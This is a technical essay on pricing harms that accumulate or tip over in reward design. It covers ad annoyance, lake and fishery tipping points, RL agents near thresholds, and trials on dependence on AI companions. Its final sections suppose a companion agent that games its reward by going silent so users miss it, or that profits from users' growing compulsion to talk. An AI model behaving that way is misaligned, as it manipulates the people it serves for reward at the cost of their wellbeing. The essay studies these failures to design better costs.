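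In the advertising example, with an overall factor of 0.9999, the weight of harm stays at 1 and the weight of revenue falls by about 1 percent per step. The agent stops after nine ads, as planned. But because it applies its first-day preferences to every later decision, the weight of revenue keeps falling, and after 30 days the agent would refuse even an ad that earned ten dollars.

To soften this, Pitis proposes mixing a little of the original weights back in at every step. With a 1 percent mix, the weight of revenue levels off at about half, and the agent accepts any ad that earns more than about 5.8 cents. The result depends heavily on the overall discount factor, which Pitis leaves open as a question of values. If that factor were 0.99 instead of 0.9999, the weight of revenue would stay at 1 and the weight of harm would climb towards 100.

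When the harm curve is linear and its half-life is known, charging for the harm in advance is simpler and more accurate. The agent then accepts any ad that earns more than 3.46 cents, regardless of the day.

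## Lakes, fisheries and other systems with tipping points

An advance charge for an ad works because annoyance fades once the ads stop, but a polluted lake may stay polluted even after the pollution falls back to its earlier level. Farm runoff carries phosphorus into the water, where it feeds algae. The lake can stay clear for years as the inflow grows, until a small further increase turns it green and murky. A *tipping point* is a level beyond which a system moves to a different, lasting condition. This is a threshold harm, but the threshold comes from how the lake works, not from a harm curve the designer chose.

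### How a lake tips

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, analysed this problem with one state variable and one control. Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, use this version of the lake model:

x′ = x − bx + x^q/(1 + x^q) + a.

Here x is the phosphorus in the lake, a is the amount that flows in during the step (the *loading*), and b is the share that the lake loses. The fraction is the phosphorus that the mud releases back into the water. It is tiny when x is small, then rises steeply and levels off near 1.

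The table shows where the lake settles for q = 2 and b = 0.52 as the loading rises slowly from zero to 0.08 and then slowly falls.

| Loading | Phosphorus while the loading rises | Phosphorus while the loading falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The lake tips at a loading of about 0.074 and doesn't clear until the loading falls below about 0.020. This dependence on the earlier path is called *hysteresis*, and the magnets in the battery section have it too.

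Carpenter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of lake. A reversible lake recovers at once, in proportion to the cut in phosphorus. A hysteretic lake recovers only after extreme cuts that last for some time. An irreversible lake doesn't recover through phosphorus cuts alone. With q = 2, a lake is reversible when b is above about 0.65, hysteretic when b is between 0.5 and 0.65, and irreversible when b is below 0.5. The 0.5 boundary also appears in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel.

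Meyers describes Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus from outside sources by 80 percent. But by 1981 the lake still lacked oxygen because its sediment kept releasing phosphorus.

### What the state must contain

A cost based only on the current loading can't represent this harm. Suppose the lake has settled at a loading of 0.06 and the agent raises the loading to 0.08. Phosphorus rises slowly at first, from 0.17 to 0.35 over 20 steps. If the agent returns the loading to 0.06 after 30 steps, the lake recovers, but if the agent waits 40 steps, phosphorus has passed 0.5 and the lake turns murky even though the loading is back at 0.06.

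A lake's phosphorus stock supplies information that the current loading lacks. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) models the lake users' benefit as ln u and their cost as cx², where u is the phosphorus loading, x is the stock and c is a constant. Both terms depend only on current values, so the total is an ordinary sum. The stock also reflects disturbances that a record of loadings would miss. For example, according to *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States*, cutting the underwater plants may tip a lake whose loading lies between the two critical values.

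One stock is enough to describe a lake only if the amount of phosphorus in the mud is fixed. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2025), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, also study a version with a second variable for the phosphorus in the mud. This amount can change very slowly. In the *Time scale of resilience loss* model, permanent burial removes only 0.1 percent of it a year. Two lakes with equally clear water can therefore have very different futures if their mud contains different amounts of phosphorus.

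Other systems need a single yes-or-no entry. In *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2026), Ted To models a resource, such as a fish stock, that grows quickly in one regime and slowly in another. The resource enters the slow regime when its stock falls below a lower threshold and returns to the fast regime only when the stock rises to a higher one. If the thresholds are 40 and 60, a stock of 50 can be in either regime, depending on which threshold it crossed last. The agent therefore has to store the stock and one bit, s, which is 1 in the fast regime and 0 in the slow one. This bit works like one switch of the Preisach model.

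### Three ways to charge for a crossing

Suppose a healthy fishery earns 10 a year and a collapsed one earns 4. If the collapse is permanent and γ is 0.99, the lost income is worth 6/(1 − 0.99) = 600 at the time of the collapse. The designer can represent this loss in any of three ways:

- charge 600 once, when the fishery collapses;
- charge 6 in every year of collapse;
- add no charge, and let the agent's income fall from 10 to 4.

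The first two are correct only if the agent's reward stays at 10 after the collapse. If the reward already falls to 4, a yearly charge of 6 counts the same loss twice. Suppose an extra catch is worth 20 and has a 2.5 percent chance of causing the collapse. The expected loss is 15, so the catch is worthwhile, but an agent that counts the loss twice expects to lose 30 and refuses. A separate charge would also double count the loss in the lake model, because cx² already rises when the lake tips. A separate charge is correct only for losses that the reward leaves out, such as an office worker's exhaustion.

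The three methods also differ when the system can recover. If the fish have a 2 percent chance of returning each year, the expected loss falls to

6/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98) = 201.

The second and third methods adjust to this automatically. The one-time charge stays at 600, three times too high, and gives the agent no reason to help the fish return. Refunding the 600 when the fish return fixes both problems because it turns the one-time charge into increment pricing.

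### When the best plan is to give up

Even a correct charge doesn't guarantee that the agent will repair the damage. The lake model can have a *Skiba point*, a starting level of phosphorus from which two plans are equally good, one leading to a clear lake and the other to a murky one. Above this level, the agent would lose more by cleaning up the lake than it would gain.

To finds the same in the fishery model. Recovery requires a period of small harvests, and if the stock is low enough, this period is too long to be worthwhile. With two thresholds, even a tiny drop below the lower one can become permanent if growth in the slow regime is poor enough. The fish could recover, but the best plan under the model's discounting is to keep harvesting the depleted stock. Real fish stocks can also recover slowly even when harvests are limited. To gives the example of the northwest Atlantic cod fishery,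 which collapsed in the early 1990s and has not recovered after more than three decades of restricted harvests.

A threshold harm to a person creates the same risk. Once the person is past the threshold, further exposure adds nothing to the yearly charge, so an agent that judges recovery not worthwhile has no reason to limit exposure. To prevent this, the designer could add a charge for exposure itself, or impose a limit that keeps the person below the threshold in every run.

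### Learning near a cliff

An agent that learns from its rewards gets little warning of a sudden jump in cost. If crossing level 10 incurs a cost of 100 and lower levels incur none, levels 5 and 9 look equally safe to the agent. The lake's cost doesn't jump suddenly, but it also gives little warning. In the example above, 20 steps after the increase in loading, the cost cx² is only about one eighteenth of its eventual value.

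Strnad and colleagues tested two rewards on models of the climate and economy in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019). The first was binary, 1 if the world was within set environmental and economic limits and 0 otherwise. The second was the distance from those limits. In the simpler model, agents with the distance reward always ended up in a region where the world stayed within the limits without further management. The binary reward was just as high in a region close to a limit, and some agents with that reward settled there instead. They had to keep intervening forever and could no longer reach the safer region.

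In a larger model, agents often first learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60, and this inaction broke a limit only after year 100. They needed many more training runs to learn to act early.

Smoothing the cliff can help an agent learn, but it also changes which policy is best. Suppose each unit of the level is worth 3, and the designer replaces the cliff at 10 with a cost that rises evenly from 0 at level 6 to 100 at level 10. The agent stops at 6 and gives up almost 12 in value to avoid levels that do no harm. Some smoothing can be accurate, though, when the level varies around the agent's target. If the level is equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 of the target, it crosses the cliff a quarter of the time when the target is 9.5. The expected cost starts to rise at a target of 9, so the agent should stop there. The designer can guide learning without changing the best policy by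 adding the ramp as reward shaping and keeping the cliff as the actual cost.

A model of the lake may not give an early warning either. Singh and colleagues compared four statistical methods for estimating the lake's properties from noisy measurements. Their estimates improved fastest near the abrupt change, when there was least time left to prevent it.

### A trained agent and a fixed rule

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues trained an agent to protect a simulated ecosystem from slowly worsening conditions. A number representing a condition such as average temperature starts at 0.19 and rises at a fixed rate unless the agent acts. The ecosystem collapses at about 0.215 and recovers only when the number falls to 0.165. The agent's benefit is proportional to the state of the ecosystem, and its cost is proportional to the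 square of its effort. There is no added penalty for a collapse, so the agent loses only future benefits.

The researchers compared the agent with a rule that exactly cancels the deterioration. The rule keeps conditions at 0.19, where the ecosystem can be either healthy or collapsed. Random events eventually caused most of the simulated ecosystems to collapse, and the rule was too weak to restore them.

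At first, the trained agent spent much more and earned less than the rule, but it overtook the rule by about step 200. It kept the ecosystem a little further from the tipping point and sharply increased its effort when the danger grew. If the ecosystem collapsed anyway, the agent usually spent enough to restore it. In 3 of 100 runs, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the agent gave up.

The agent learned the value of a safety margin without a separate penalty, but the comparison was a weak test. The study didn't include a fixed rule with slightly more effort than the deterioration required, which would also have built up a margin. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues say that the agent's policy was probably not optimal and that standard theory doesn't apply because conditions change over time. Adding the current conditions to the state would make the theory apply.

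### An unknown threshold

The designer often doesn't know where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the agent has reached 4 without tipping the system. The threshold must then be between 4 and 10, so moving to 5 carries a 1 in 6 risk of tipping it. If the system survives, the agent can return to 5 later without risk, provided the threshold doesn't move. The state must therefore include the highest level reached so far, m, as well as the current level.

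Let P(m) be the probability, judged at the start, that the threshold is at or below m. If the system hasn't tipped, the risk of raising the highest level from m to m′ is

[P(m′) − P(m)] / [1 − P(m)].

| Move | Highest level before | Risk if not yet tipped | Rise in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 4/10 | 0.4 |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| 5 to 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 6 | 5 | 1/5 | 0.1 |

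The last column adds up to 0.6, the chance that the whole path crosses the threshold. If crossing costs K, the designer can charge K times the rise in P at each step. This is increment pricing applied to a probability, and there are no refunds because the highest level never falls. The charge for the move from 4 to 5 is 0.1K when judged from the start, because the system has a 0.6 chance of reaching 4 untipped and then a 1/6 chance of tipping. If the state records that the system hasn't tipped, the charge for the same move is K/6.

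Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, prove that two such variables are enough for a resource with randomly changing reserves. Their system tips when reserves fall too low, so they store the lowest level so far. They weight each unit the agent extracts by the probability that the system hasn't tipped. At each new low, they multiply the change in that probability by the value of what would be left after tipping. This value already includes the lost future income, so a further penalty for the same loss would count it twice.

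In some cases their problem has no best policy. The agent wants to extract a large amount at once, but only if this won't cross the threshold, and it can't know beforehand whether it will. It can get arbitrarily close to the best possible value by extracting fast enough and stopping as soon as the system tips.

That requires the agent to notice immediately when the system tips. Décamps and colleagues cite other models in which the catastrophe appears only after a delay. If the delay is ten steps, an agent that has just reached 5 can't yet treat 5 as safe, and it has to remember when it reached each recent high. A person's threshold may also change. A worker who tolerated five interruptions on Monday may find five too many after a bad night.

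The charge also depends on the range the designer assumes for the threshold. If they spread the threshold evenly over 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the risk of moving from 4 to 5 falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 96. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work with a similar effect. Decision-makers first reduced pollution as uncertainty about the threshold grew, but when uncertainty was high they could return to polluting heavily, because they no longer knew whether restraint would make much difference. Carpenter and colleagues found that random weather, policy delays and uncertain parameters usually lower the best phosphorus input, compared with a model that leaves them out.

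### Optimal, sustainable and safe

An agent can know all the risks and still choose a policy that regularly causes collapse. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) show this in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, using a model with two states, prosperous and degraded. In the prosperous state, a cautious action earns r_l and carries no risk. A risky action has a probability δ of causing a collapse and earning nothing, and otherwise earns r_h. The agent earns nothing in the degraded state, where each cautious action has a probability ρ of restoring prosperity.

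The cautious policy always takes the cautious action, while the risky policy takes it only in the degraded state. Barfuss and colleagues measure the value of a state as the discounted average reward per step from then on. For the risky policy, the two values are

prosperous: r_h(1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / D,

degraded: r_h(1 − δ)ργ / D,

where D = 1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ. The cautious policy has a value of r_l in the prosperous state. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in either state. It is *sustainable* if every state it eventually visits has at least a chosen minimum value, r_min. It is *safe* if it eventually visits only the prosperous state.

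The table uses r_h = 10, r_l = 5, r_min = 3 and ρ = 0.2.

| δ | γ | Risky policy: value when prosperous | Value when degraded | Optimal policy | Sustainable? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | Risky | No | No |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 4.4 | Risky | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Risky | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | Risky | No | No |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 | Cautious | Yes | Yes |

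The risky policy tends to be optimal when collapse is unlikely or the agent is short-sighted. It is sustainable only when collapse is unlikely and the agent is far-sighted enough to give weight to the recovery. It is never safe, because it will eventually cause a collapse. The cautious policy is always safe, and is sustainable whenever r_l is at least r_min.

A longer planning horizon helped the advertising agent count lasting harm, but it doesn't remove the conflict here. With δ = 0.1 and no discounting, the risky policy is still optimal and still unsafe. If r_min were 7, the risky policy would also be unsustainable, but so would the cautious one.

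The definition of sustainability poorly captures harm that people suffer now. In the second row, the degraded state counts as acceptable because the agent expects to earn rewards after recovery, even though it earns nothing during the collapse.

Barfuss and colleagues also varied all the parameters evenly between 0 and 1. In about 45 percent of cases, the policy met all three standards or none. In the rest, the most common result was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe.

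They then made rough estimates for real systems. For farmland that degrades in about 100 years and recovers in about 300, the risky policy is very likely to be optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. With γ = 0.97 and the rewards in the table, the policy's value is 7.7 on healthy land and only 0.7 on degraded land. For the climate, where recovery is extremely slow, the optimal policy is probably the cautious one if collapse would take about 20 years and the risky one if it would take 50 or more. The estimates for fisheries were too uncertain to show which policy is optimal.

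In the model, the only penalty for collapse is the lost reward. In the second row of the table, adding a charge of more than about 7.5 per degraded step would make the cautious policy optimal. Such a charge wouldn't double-count anything if it represented harm to people whose losses aren't included in the agent's reward.

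## Dependence on AI companions: what the trials say about the shape of the harm

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company or emotional support. Someone who talks to one every day may come to want the conversations more while enjoying them less. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, model this combination for goods such as cigarettes. They summarise a person's past use in a stock S, which fades like the harm levels for annoyance and fatigue but also makes further use more attractive.

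### A stock of past use

If c is the present rate of use, the stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS − g(D),

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off, D is what the person spends on speeding this up, and g(D) is the result of that spending. Let u be the person's utility at one moment, which depends on c, S and the amount y of everything else they consume. Over a life of length T, total utility is

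∫₀ᵀ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt,

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The integral is a sum over very short steps. It works like level pricing, because each moment's utility depends on past use only through S.

The stock has two effects. *Tolerance* means that the same amount gives less satisfaction after heavier past use, and *reinforcement* means that using more now leads to using more later. Suppose a person's utility in one step is

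2a − a² − 3S + aS,

where a is the hours they use the product. A new user, with S = 0, does best with one hour and gets a utility of 1. At S = 1, the best choice is an hour and a half, with a utility of −0.75, compared with −3 for not using it at all. The person is worse off than before they started, yet a day without the product now costs them 2.25 instead of 1. A company that measured the product's value by how much people would miss it today would conclude that the value had more than doubled.

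Whether use settles down depends on how fast the stock fades. Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) uses the rule S′ = (1 − d)(S + a), which is the satiation rule from the song model with ρ = 1 − d. Suppose each hour also costs 2.4 in money or effort, and the person considers only the present step. The person then uses the product only if S is above 0.4, for (S − 0.4)/2 hours. If half the stock survives each step, it shrinks toward zero from any starting level. If 80 percent survives, the stock shrinks from any level below 0.8 and grows from any level above it. This level is a tipping point like the lake's. Becker and Murphy call such a level an unstable steady state and use it to explain why few people consume small amounts of a highly addictive good.

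### Whether users foresee the harm

Becker and Murphy assume that people consider the future effects of their use and make plans they will still want to follow later. If this were true of companion users, their decision to keep talking would already account for the harm to themselves, and a separate penalty would count it twice.

Gruber and Köszegi's main objection is that people don't stick to such plans. In their model, a person at step t values the future as

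Uₜ + β(γUₜ₊₁ + γ²Uₜ₊₂ + …),

where β is below 1 and reduces the weight of everything after the present step. Let β be 0.6 and γ close to 1, and suppose quitting costs 10 at once and brings benefits of 15 later. Quitting today is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, while quitting tomorrow is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3. The person plans to quit tomorrow, and makes the same plan again the next day.

The evidence on smoking supports part of each view. Gruber and Köszegi found that smoking falls after a state announces a cigarette tax increase but before the increase takes effect, so smokers do look ahead. But they also cite a survey in which 56 percent of high school seniors who smoked expected not to be smoking five years later, and only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, the seniors who expected to quit were as likely to be smoking five years later as those who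 expected to continue. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than in Becker and Murphy's model, because it should also cover the harm smokers do to themselves. By the same reasoning, the designer of a companion can't treat continued use as proof that the user benefits.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people talk to a friendly chatbot. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a second survey about a month later.

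The researchers controlled the model's warmth by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers scaled by a multiplier λ, to the model's internal activity. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each person got one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

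The next table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer models |
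| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the end |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's liking for the warm models faded while their attachment grew. The averages support this, with two qualifications. About half of the narrowing in the engagement gap between warm and cold models came from higher ratings of the cold models, which rose by 0.19 points per session while ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the rise may partly be a reaction to that.

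Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so a cost that keeps rising with warmth would be wrong. The researchers tested 100 models and found that the typical one released in 2025 was at about 0.28. The trial can't show whether the harm is additive, because each person's model had the same strength every day.

After four weeks, warm models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

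### One extra case in 23 people

Averages can hide a few badly affected people, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted separate trends for each person in liking and in wanting, which they measured by sadness at parting. Both rose for 45 percent of people and both fell for 18 percent. For 14 percent, liking rose and wanting fell. The remaining 23 percent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence.

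They report the effect of the warm models on this last group as a *number needed to harm*, the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to be affected:

1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, a difference in risk of 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 implies that the risk was about 25 percent with warm models and 21 percent with cold ones. The number needed to harm was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for emotional conversations with a warm model compared with political conversations with a cold one, a difference in risk of 9 percentage points.

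Kirk and colleagues describe the combined effect as considerably stronger, but it follows almost entirely from the two separate effects. When the groups are of equal size, the difference between the two extreme combinations equals the sum of the two average differences, whether or not the factors reinforce each other. Here that sum is 2/23, or one in 11.5.

This calculation counts a person as harmed if one trend pointed down and the other up, whether or not they had lost control of their use or suffered because of it. A designer can use the number to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to set the size of a cost.

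### Other trials and surveys

An earlier trial also suggests that people's preferences can change before their well-being does. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of daily chatbot use for four weeks and found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they already felt worse.

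*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same trial. Among people who discussed personal matters with the chatbot, the preference for talking to a human about such matters fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger change over five weeks in 149 people. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among the 89 participants asked to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day than among the others. A quarter of the original participants dropped out, and the study ended when the assigned use did.

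Some evidence also suggests that companions are not unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. If a trial compares a companion with no activity, researchers could therefore mistake an ordinary daily habit for attachment.

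Some of the harm may come from lost human contact. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which users of a chatbot that habitually agreed with them became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

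*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This is a correlation, and people with few friends may turn to chatbots more.

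The survey is weak evidence about how quickly harm fades, because most respondents were still using chatbots. The standardised coefficient linking intensity of use in the two surveys was 0.43. Treating this as the share of harm that remains after a year would give a half-life of about ten months, but would mistake continued use for slow recovery. The 108 people who had stopped would be more informative, but they chose to stop, and people who find stopping easy may recover faster than others.

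Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a withdrawal trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person during the trial. Two weeks after the trial ended, that group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

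The benefit was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent on it each day. If the stock faded quickly, we would expect the opposite. With a half-life of two weeks and steady daily use, someone who had used ChatGPT for six months would have almost the same stock as someone who had used it for two years, while doubling the daily time would double the stock. Either the stock fades over many months or people who adopted ChatGPT early differ in some other way.

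Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to companions. The follow-up also doesn't measure how fast the effect of abstaining wears off, because the 14-day group reported using AI less after they were free to resume. Before the final survey, 26 percent of the one-day group and 14 percent of the 14-day group dropped out. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but the adjustment assumes that the available data explain who left.

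### Why one harm level is too few

A single stock can both lower liking and raise wanting, as in Becker and Murphy's model, but the two then have to recover together. If a month's break removes most of the wanting, it must also restore most of the liking.

Songs recover their appeal after a pause, and a chatbot's jokes may too. The desire to talk to it could last much longer, or grow during the pause because the person misses the conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, enjoyment changed steadily while sadness rose mostly at the end, which is weak evidence for two levels. The four combinations of trends also fit two levels better than one, although a single level that affects people differently could produce them.

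The levels may also carry over from one product to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 companion users to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, the users' views of the chatbot had begun to converge on their views of their own companions. A designer who starts every new customer at zero could therefore underestimate the levels of people who come from another service.

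### What four weeks leave open

The recovery rate is the largest gap in the evidence. The extra sadness with warm models was about 4.7 points in week 1 and 7.4 in week 4, calculated from Kirk and colleagues' average difference and weekly trend. The table shows two models of the harm that fit both figures. In the first, each conversation adds sadness that halves every 3.6 sessions. In the second, a warm model adds 3.8 points for as long as the person uses it, and each week of use adds another 0.9 points that never fade.

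| Time | Fast-fading level | Permanent increase |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Week 2 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Week 4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Four weeks after the last session | 0.2 | 3.7 |

During the trial, the two models' predictions never differ by more than one point on a 100-point scale. A month later, one model predicts almost complete recovery, while the other predicts no recovery of the accumulated part of the harm. Power-law fading, as in memory, would give a recovery between the two.

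The single-session group reveals little about the shape of the harm. It showed no significant effect of warm models on the intention to seek companionship a month later. If the full trial's 5.8-point effect were the sum of 20 equal contributions, one session would add about 0.3 points, too little for the study to detect. The result is therefore consistent with an additive harm that never fades, a harm that fades within a month, and a threshold that one session doesn't reach. None of these people had developed a habit, so their results can't show how someone recovers from one.

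A ceiling is just as uncertain. The difference in engagement could keep falling in a straight line, reaching zero about 12 sessions after the trial and then reversing, or it could level off at 3 points. Halfway through the trial, these two paths differ by only 1.5 points.

The trial couldn't have detected a threshold at, say, an hour a day either, because nobody was asked to talk for more than about ten minutes.

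### A trial that could measure recovery

A better trial would vary the length of the daily conversations as well as the chatbot's warmth. Some people might talk for 10 minutes a day and others for 30 or 60, with a word-game group for comparison. To test whether timing matters, some should talk for the same weekly total in different patterns, such as 30 minutes every day or 105 minutes on two days a week.

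The researchers would then withdraw each person's chatbot after 2, 6 or 12 weeks, chosen at random. Participants would know the possible end dates, but not which one applied to them. If sadness still jumped in the last week, anticipation of a known date couldn't be the reason. Comparing people who stopped after different periods would also show whether longer use slows recovery.

Researchers should measure sadness, the desire to talk to the chatbot, enjoyment of other activities, and hours spent with people 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 days after withdrawal, the same schedule as for lost trust. On day 30, they could let half the participants talk to the chatbot once more. If those participants enjoyed the conversation as much as their first but wanted another more strongly than they did then, the two levels must have recovered at different rates.

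Such a trial would need about 1,150 people per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of telling apart the two predictions in the last row of the table. This assumes that individual sadness ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers would reduce the number needed.

Making people dependent in order to study them would also be unethical. To study high doses, researchers could instead recruit people who already use companions heavily and randomly assign some of them to a supervised break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. Researchers would need to keep following people who resumed early or left the study, since they may recover most slowly.

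### A cost with two levels

Until such a trial exists, a designer can write down a cost that fits the present findings, provided that the assumptions stay visible. Let m be the number of ten-minute conversations in a day, a the person's habituation to the chatbot, and w their wanting. The two levels change as

a′ = ρₐa + m

w′ = ρ_w·w + g(λ)m,

and the cost of the day is

k·a·m + p·w + q·m.

The three terms are lost enjoyment, the discomfort of wanting, and time taken from other people. If the agent's reward comes from users' ratings, the designer should leave out lost enjoyment, because the ratings already fall when enjoyment does.

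| Parameter | Meaning | What the trials support | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(λ) | Wanting added by one conversation | Highest at λ = 0.5 | 1 at λ = 0.5 (a choice of unit), assumed elsewhere |
| ρₐ | Share of habituation left after a day | Nothing about recovery | 0.933, assumed |
| k | Enjoyment lost per unit of habituation | A fall of about 3 points in 20 sessions with warm models | 0.3, if ρₐ is right |
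| ρ_w | Share of wanting left after a day | Anything from 0.83 to 1 | 0.993, assumed |
| p | Cost of one unit of wanting for a day | Nothing | Assumed, partly a value judgement |
| q | Cost of time taken from other people | Direction only, mostly from practical use | Assumed |

The second term applies on silent days too. With the example values, 20 days of silence remove 75 percent of the habituation but only 13 percent of the wanting. An agent rewarded for enjoyable conversations could learn to go silent so that the chatbot feels fresh again, while the person keeps missing it. If the designer penalized wanting only during conversations, the agent would incur no penalty for these absences.

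Because the cost of wanting is proportional to w, an advance charge per conversation might seem enough. It isn't if wanting leads people to talk more, because today's conversation then causes later ones. Suppose daily use is m = m₀ + r·w, where r is another assumed parameter. At λ = 0.5, wanting then changes as

w′ = (ρ_w + r)w + m₀,

and it grows without limit if ρ_w + r is 1 or more. If wanting halves every 3.6 days, this happens when each unit makes the person talk for about 105 seconds more per day. If it halves every 100 days, about 4 seconds are enough. An agent rewarded for time spent talking would benefit from this growth, just as the search robot benefited from distrust.

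Limiting daily use stops the growth for any value of r. But even with at most one conversation a day, wanting could still reach 5.7 units at the faster recovery rate and 145 units at the slower one.
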